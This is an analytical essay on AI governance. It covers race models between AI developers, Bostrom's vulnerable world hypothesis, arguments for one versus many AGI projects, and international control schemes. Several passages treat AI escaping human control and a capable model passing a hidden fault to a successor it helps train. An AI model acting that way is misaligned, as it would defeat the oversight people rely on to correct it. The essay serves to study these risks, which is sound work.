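The calculation assumes that the harm speeds up as much as the technical work. Some harms wouldn't, because it still takes time to build factories or win elections. AI that helps people notice problems sooner could make these slow harms easier to correct than they are now.

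For a model served online, faster progress mainly reduces the time until irreversible harm. A capable model might help train its successor before anyone noticed a fault, and the successor could inherit that fault. Published weights are already almost impossible to recall, so the danger is that misuse would follow publication more quickly. Defenders would also get better AI sooner, but they would still have to persuade people to install the fixes.

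Waiting for a ruler to die would become a much worse remedy. A dictator who has already ruled for 20 years might easily rule for another 10. If AI produced a century of technological progress in that decade, his country would go through all of it under him.

### Temporary mistakes

A mistake can be catastrophic even if people correct it fairly soon, as happened with the Great Leap Forward. The damage from a mistake is roughly its yearly harm multiplied by the number of years it lasts, plus any permanent losses. Correcting the mistake reduces the first part but can't reverse permanent losses that have already happened. Pol Pot's regime lasted less than four years, but it killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, around a fifth of Cambodia's population.

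A mistake can be much shorter than its consequences. At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators ran a badly planned safety test on a reactor with a serious design flaw, and its power surged out of control within seconds. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year, and most of the area around the plant is still closed 40 years later.

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill says that if humans went extinct but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Extinction would still be a catastrophe for everyone who died, even if a new civilisation arose millions of years later.

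A short-lived government could also make a choice with permanent effects. MacAskill gives the example of dividing up other star systems once people can send machines to settle them. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever receives them first could keep them indefinitely. A government that allowed a few companies to claim them all could lose the next election, and its successor might be unable to take them back.

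## Whether more independent actors make the transition safer

Spreading power over AI can mean requiring more people within a project to agree before it acts, which makes mistakes easier to stop. It can also mean having more independent projects, but then more people are in a position to make a mistake. Few people object to more checks within a project. The dispute is mostly about how many independent projects there should be.

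### How a race erodes safety

Rivals may skip precautions in order to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out how far this could go when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions.
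- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity. It is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

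In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n)

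(If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.)

When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Each team makes the best choice it can given what the others do, although all would prefer a race in which everybody was careful. Wise leaders would therefore not be enough to make such a race safe.

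Halving the enmity between teams helps as much as halving the number of teams, because the formula multiplies the two. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still have a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

More teams can even be safer if each knows its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

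Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. In the example with two teams and maximum enmity, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions.

### When rivals can hold back

Teams in that race choose once and cannot react to each other, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

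If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep pace with safety research without a government forcing them to. Between these extremes, either outcome can be stable, so the firms may race only because each expects the other to.

Because the firms in this model care only about their own profits, they tolerate a great deal of danger. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, while keeping pace with safety research raises them by 5 per cent. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research only if the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 5 per cent. Most people outside the two firms would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

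Secrecy makes restraint harder here, whereas in the earlier model it made the race safer. Suppose one firm keeps to half speed while the other secretly races. The cheat gains three months of full-speed work if nobody finds out for six months, but only about two weeks' worth if its rival notices after one month. The effect of secrecy differs because the earlier model describes a single contest, in which a leader who knows a rival is close is tempted to gamble. This model covers a longer period, in which a firm's promises are more believable if its rival can watch it.

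*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more gloomily, that even the prospect of an enormous disaster may not deter anyone. If the disaster would harm every player equally, it cancels out when each compares waiting with going ahead. This holds only if waiting doesn't make the disaster less likely, for example because a rival will go ahead anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one player's pause can lead to a joint pause, so greater danger does encourage restraint.

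Real competitors may not calculate this carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race over several rounds, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. Heads of state have far more at stake than these players, but also more advisers, so it is unclear whether they would react more or less strongly.

Competitors can also benefit from being careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) mentions legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems as reasons rivals might not neglect safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too.

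If states race anyway, each one that risks losing control of AI adds to the total danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. It compares several powers taking that risk to Russian roulette. If three powers each accepted an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 27 per cent.

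### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A race gives careful people a reason to take risks, but some technologies would be dangerous even without a race, because too many people had them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people could not uninvent it.

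Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

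His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to use one and impossible to deter. Even at one in a million, a world of eight billion people would contain about 8,000 such people. If only ten randomly chosen people had the bomb, the chance that at least one of them was such a person would be about 1 in 100,000. Rulers are not chosen at random and may be worse than average, but restricting access would still greatly reduce the risk.

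A technology that only a few governments have can also endanger the world if it gives them a strong reason to strike first. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could have destroyed all the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Either government could then have attacked out of fear that the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war.

A scientific error could cause a disaster even without rivals. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But in 1954 American scientists predicted that a bomb called Castle Bravo would release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. If scientists had made such an error about the atmosphere, a single project could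 have killed everyone.

Bostrom then supposes that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. The project's leaders might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Hitler would get one first. In this version, the scientists know about the danger but accept it because they are in a race.

His general solution would require states to be able to stop any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction, and some global authority to be able to stop states from doing so. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's income.

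Bostrom acknowledges that both parts could help a tyrant. A world government would be a single point of failure, since whoever captured it might never allow anyone to try a better system. But his argument calls only for a reliable way to prevent a few acts that almost everyone opposes, which doesn't require one ruler to decide everything else.

### Could a secure ruler become a better one?

One LessWrong writer goes much further and argues that putting superintelligence under the control of one person, or a small group, may be the least bad option. The writer claims that past rulers did so much harm because rivals threatened them, they needed other people's labour and land, and their subordinates lied to them. For example, a Soviet party boss in Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals to keep up the pretence that he crippled later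 output. On this view, a ruler with an obedient and honest superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would not be misled by false reports, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing.

The post also questions whether widely shared superintelligence could be stable. If millions of people had AI that could invent weapons or improve itself, somebody would have to monitor them all, and those monitors would hold the concentrated power that sharing was meant to avoid. The post estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good outcome if one person keeps control, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a terrible one. It favours broad access to current, weaker models, and prefers a slowdown or pause to either one person controlling superintelligence or millions sharing it.

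Those percentages are guesses about a position that nobody has ever held. The historical support is also thin. One of the main examples is serfdom in imperial Russia, and the writer admits to having learned about the period only by asking AI models.

A ruler becomes secure only after winning, and the writer accepts that competing for power makes people worse. The winner might improve over the following century, but he could make irreversible choices in his first year. An honest adviser also helps only a ruler who listens, and experiments by See and colleagues suggest that feeling powerful makes people less willing to take advice. Finally, the AI would have to be obedient, and if the ruler were wrong about that, he would not control the future.

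### The case for many AIs

In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) regards concentrated power as the greatest danger. He is a computer scientist and novelist whose family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, where, he says, the government routinely lied to its citizens. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet, not to nuclear weapons, and notes that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI wanted full control over printing presses because they might spread evil as well as good.

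Naam argues on practical grounds that people need capable AI to defend themselves. A hospital, for example, can use it to find security holes in its own software without waiting for a distant authority. He expects computer break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders, but thinks defence has the advantage in the long run. He would also like developers to use their own AIs to check one another's AIs. He thinks competition between several closed models already makes a monopoly less likely, and that models anyone can download reduce the danger further.

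AIs would be best at checking each other if they had different weaknesses, since systems trained on similar data could all miss the same fault. Even so, rivals would have a reason to publish faults that a monopolist would hide.

The printing-press comparison fits propaganda and political power much better than it fits weapons. A false pamphlet can start a riot or even a war, but other people can print a reply, and there is no similar way to answer an engineered plague. Naam seems to recognise this, since he says he would reconsider if he believed that one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. He and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about what kind of technology AI will be.

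### Nuclear weapons under a monopoly

In a 2026 column for Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu uses history to argue against monopoly. Only the United States has used atomic bombs in war, in 1945, when no other country had them. He argues that restraint began only after the Soviet Union and others acquired the bomb, and that the same might be true of AI. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, but thinks it has no reason to rush ahead with AI if that fails. He is more worried that a few very rich people might use AI to set up a global dictatorship, and proposes a special tax on their wealth.

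The claim about nuclear weapons is true, but the monopoly is one of several possible explanations. The United States dropped both bombs within four days, at the end of a total war in which it was already burning Japanese cities. It then kept its monopoly for four more years without using another bomb. If the monopoly were the main cause, those years should also have been dangerous for America's opponents.

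Fear of retaliation can't explain all the later restraint either. Britain didn't use its nuclear weapons against Argentina in the 1982 Falklands War, even though Argentina had no bomb and no ally likely to use one on its behalf. Moral revulsion and the political damage of being the first to use the bomb again must have mattered too.

The long peace between nuclear powers is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 3.8 per cent in every year since the Soviet test of 1949, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of no attack in all 77 years. The record rules out much higher annual risks, but it is compatible with risks that most people would find intolerable.

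More nuclear powers may have made an attack less likely but far more destructive. The two bombs of 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. By 1986 the superpowers' arsenals had grown to about 70,000 warheads, according to Bostrom. If a war between them would have killed 500 million people, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of it each year would have meant an average of 500,000 deaths a year.

Nuclear rivalry was stable only if each side's weapons could survive an attack. Bostrom notes that American plans leaned more towards a pre-emptive strike until the mid-1960s, when both sides gained a reasonably secure ability to retaliate. Similarly, a country with the leading AI might be tempted to attack a close rival's data centres before the rival caught up.

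The bigger problem is that deterrence works only on deliberate acts. A second AI power may discourage the first from using its systems to conquer others, but it won't prevent an engineer from misreading a safety test, and it adds another group of engineers who could make that mistake. Basu's example is therefore useful evidence about the danger of an unchecked government, but it provides very little evidence about losing control of AI.

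### Should there be one Western project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading AI developers into one project or let several continue. It compares the effects on racing, security and concentration of power.

A merger would remove most racing between Western companies, though teams inside one project could still compete. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computer chips might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could later use to slow down. But a larger organisation could be more bureaucratic, China might merge its own projects in response, and politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

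Security has a similar trade-off. A single project has fewer systems to protect and probably better access to government expertise. But it is also a much more valuable target, so it might attract earlier and more serious attacks. A very large project could also have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones.

The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western competitor able to recognise and expose its misconduct. It could keep its best systems for itself, since no rival would be selling something similar, and its leaders would work closely with the president. It could promise to sell access widely and accept outside checks, but it could later abandon those policies, whereas a company competing for customers must sell its products to survive.

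Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects would probably be harmful overall because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. People disagree partly because they have different views on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from this below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought the risk was 50 per cent would have more reason to accept a dangerous monopoly in exchange for a slower, more careful project.

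### Which harm is more likely?

Supporters of fewer projects mostly fear one reckless actor among many, and supporters of more projects fear one bad choice that nobody can stop. An invented calculation shows how the best number of projects depends on the size of each danger. Let a be the chance that any one project causes a disaster for everyone. Let b be the chance that a project without rivals makes a ruinous choice that nobody can stop, and assume that with n projects this falls to b/n. If the dangers are independent:

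total risk = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ × (1 − b/n)

The table sets b at 20 per cent.

| Number of projects | Total risk if a is 2% | Total risk if a is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 14% | 42% |
| 3 | 12% | 52% |
| 5 | 13% | 69% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |

Three projects are better than one or ten if each is fairly safe, but one is best if each is very dangerous. Even then, a 36 per cent chance of ruin would be a strong reason not to build the technology at all. Racing would make large numbers of projects worse than the table shows, because *a* would rise as more projects joined. Projects that watched one another closely could do better.

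The calculation assumes that every project is equally able to check the others, which may be wrong in practice. A more useful count would include only the actors who could refuse to go along with a bad decision. Five companies that all obey the same president provide little protection against his mistakes, while two countries that can resist each other provide more but are harder to bring under common rules.

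Requiring more people within each project to agree would reduce both a and b, but it would also delay good decisions. In a race, each project has a reason to remove these checks because they slow it down, so they may not last without some agreement between projects.

### One project under several governments

A joint project would try to keep the number of independent actors small while requiring many people to agree. Forethought explores this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as mostly work in progress. One note, *An international project to develop AGI*, sets out the advantages and disadvantages and includes a plain-English draft treaty.

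How well this design worked would depend heavily on the voting rule. If all five member governments had to approve a more powerful system, a single overconfident leader could not push ahead, but any member could threaten to block the system to win concessions on trade or territory. If a simple majority could decide, three governments could impose a catastrophic mistake on the other two.

Troops from the country hosting the data centres could also seize them quickly, and the other members' votes might then no longer count. Spreading the computers over several countries would make a seizure less useful, but would give spies more places to attack.

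Governments outside the joint project could start their own, and the joint project would then be one more competitor. Even a project that included every major power could make a shared mistake, since all its members might rely on the same safety tests. Without an independent project, there might be nobody to discover the error in time.

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs first, while America wanted inspections and controls first. The talks failed, and the arms race followed. This precedent is discouraging because a government that leads in AI would probably face the same suspicion and might be as reluctant to give up its lead.

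### Several projects under common rules

Another option, suggested by Forethought, is to keep several projects but require each to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable system. Competitors could still expose one another's misconduct, and no company could decide alone to take the most dangerous steps.

The approving body would need to know what the projects were doing, so inspectors would need access to internal systems. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities suggests that rules on released products would not be enough, because a company could build up a large lead in secret before releasing anything.

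Such a body could also become the single point of failure that the arrangement was meant to avoid. If it approved an unsafe method, every company might adopt it at once. The largest companies could also use its rules to keep out competitors if they gained too much influence over it. A national body could not stop foreign projects, so it would protect the world only as part of an international agreement.

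Forethought also suggests that governments could split the work instead. A central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt and sell them. This would spread the benefits widely while keeping the riskiest work in one place. But as long as the central project kept its newest model to itself, its leaders would have a better model than anyone else, and they could stop sharing.

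All these agreements would take time. Bostrom observes that decades of effort achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, although both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. Governments might not agree that AI posed a danger until they had very little time left to act.

Without a treaty, rivals could threaten to sabotage each other's data centres if one side seemed to be getting too far ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) on how such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The threats would not require a common authority, and they might make both governments more cautious. But they would depend on each leader correctly judging what the other's computers were doing, and a mistake could start a war.
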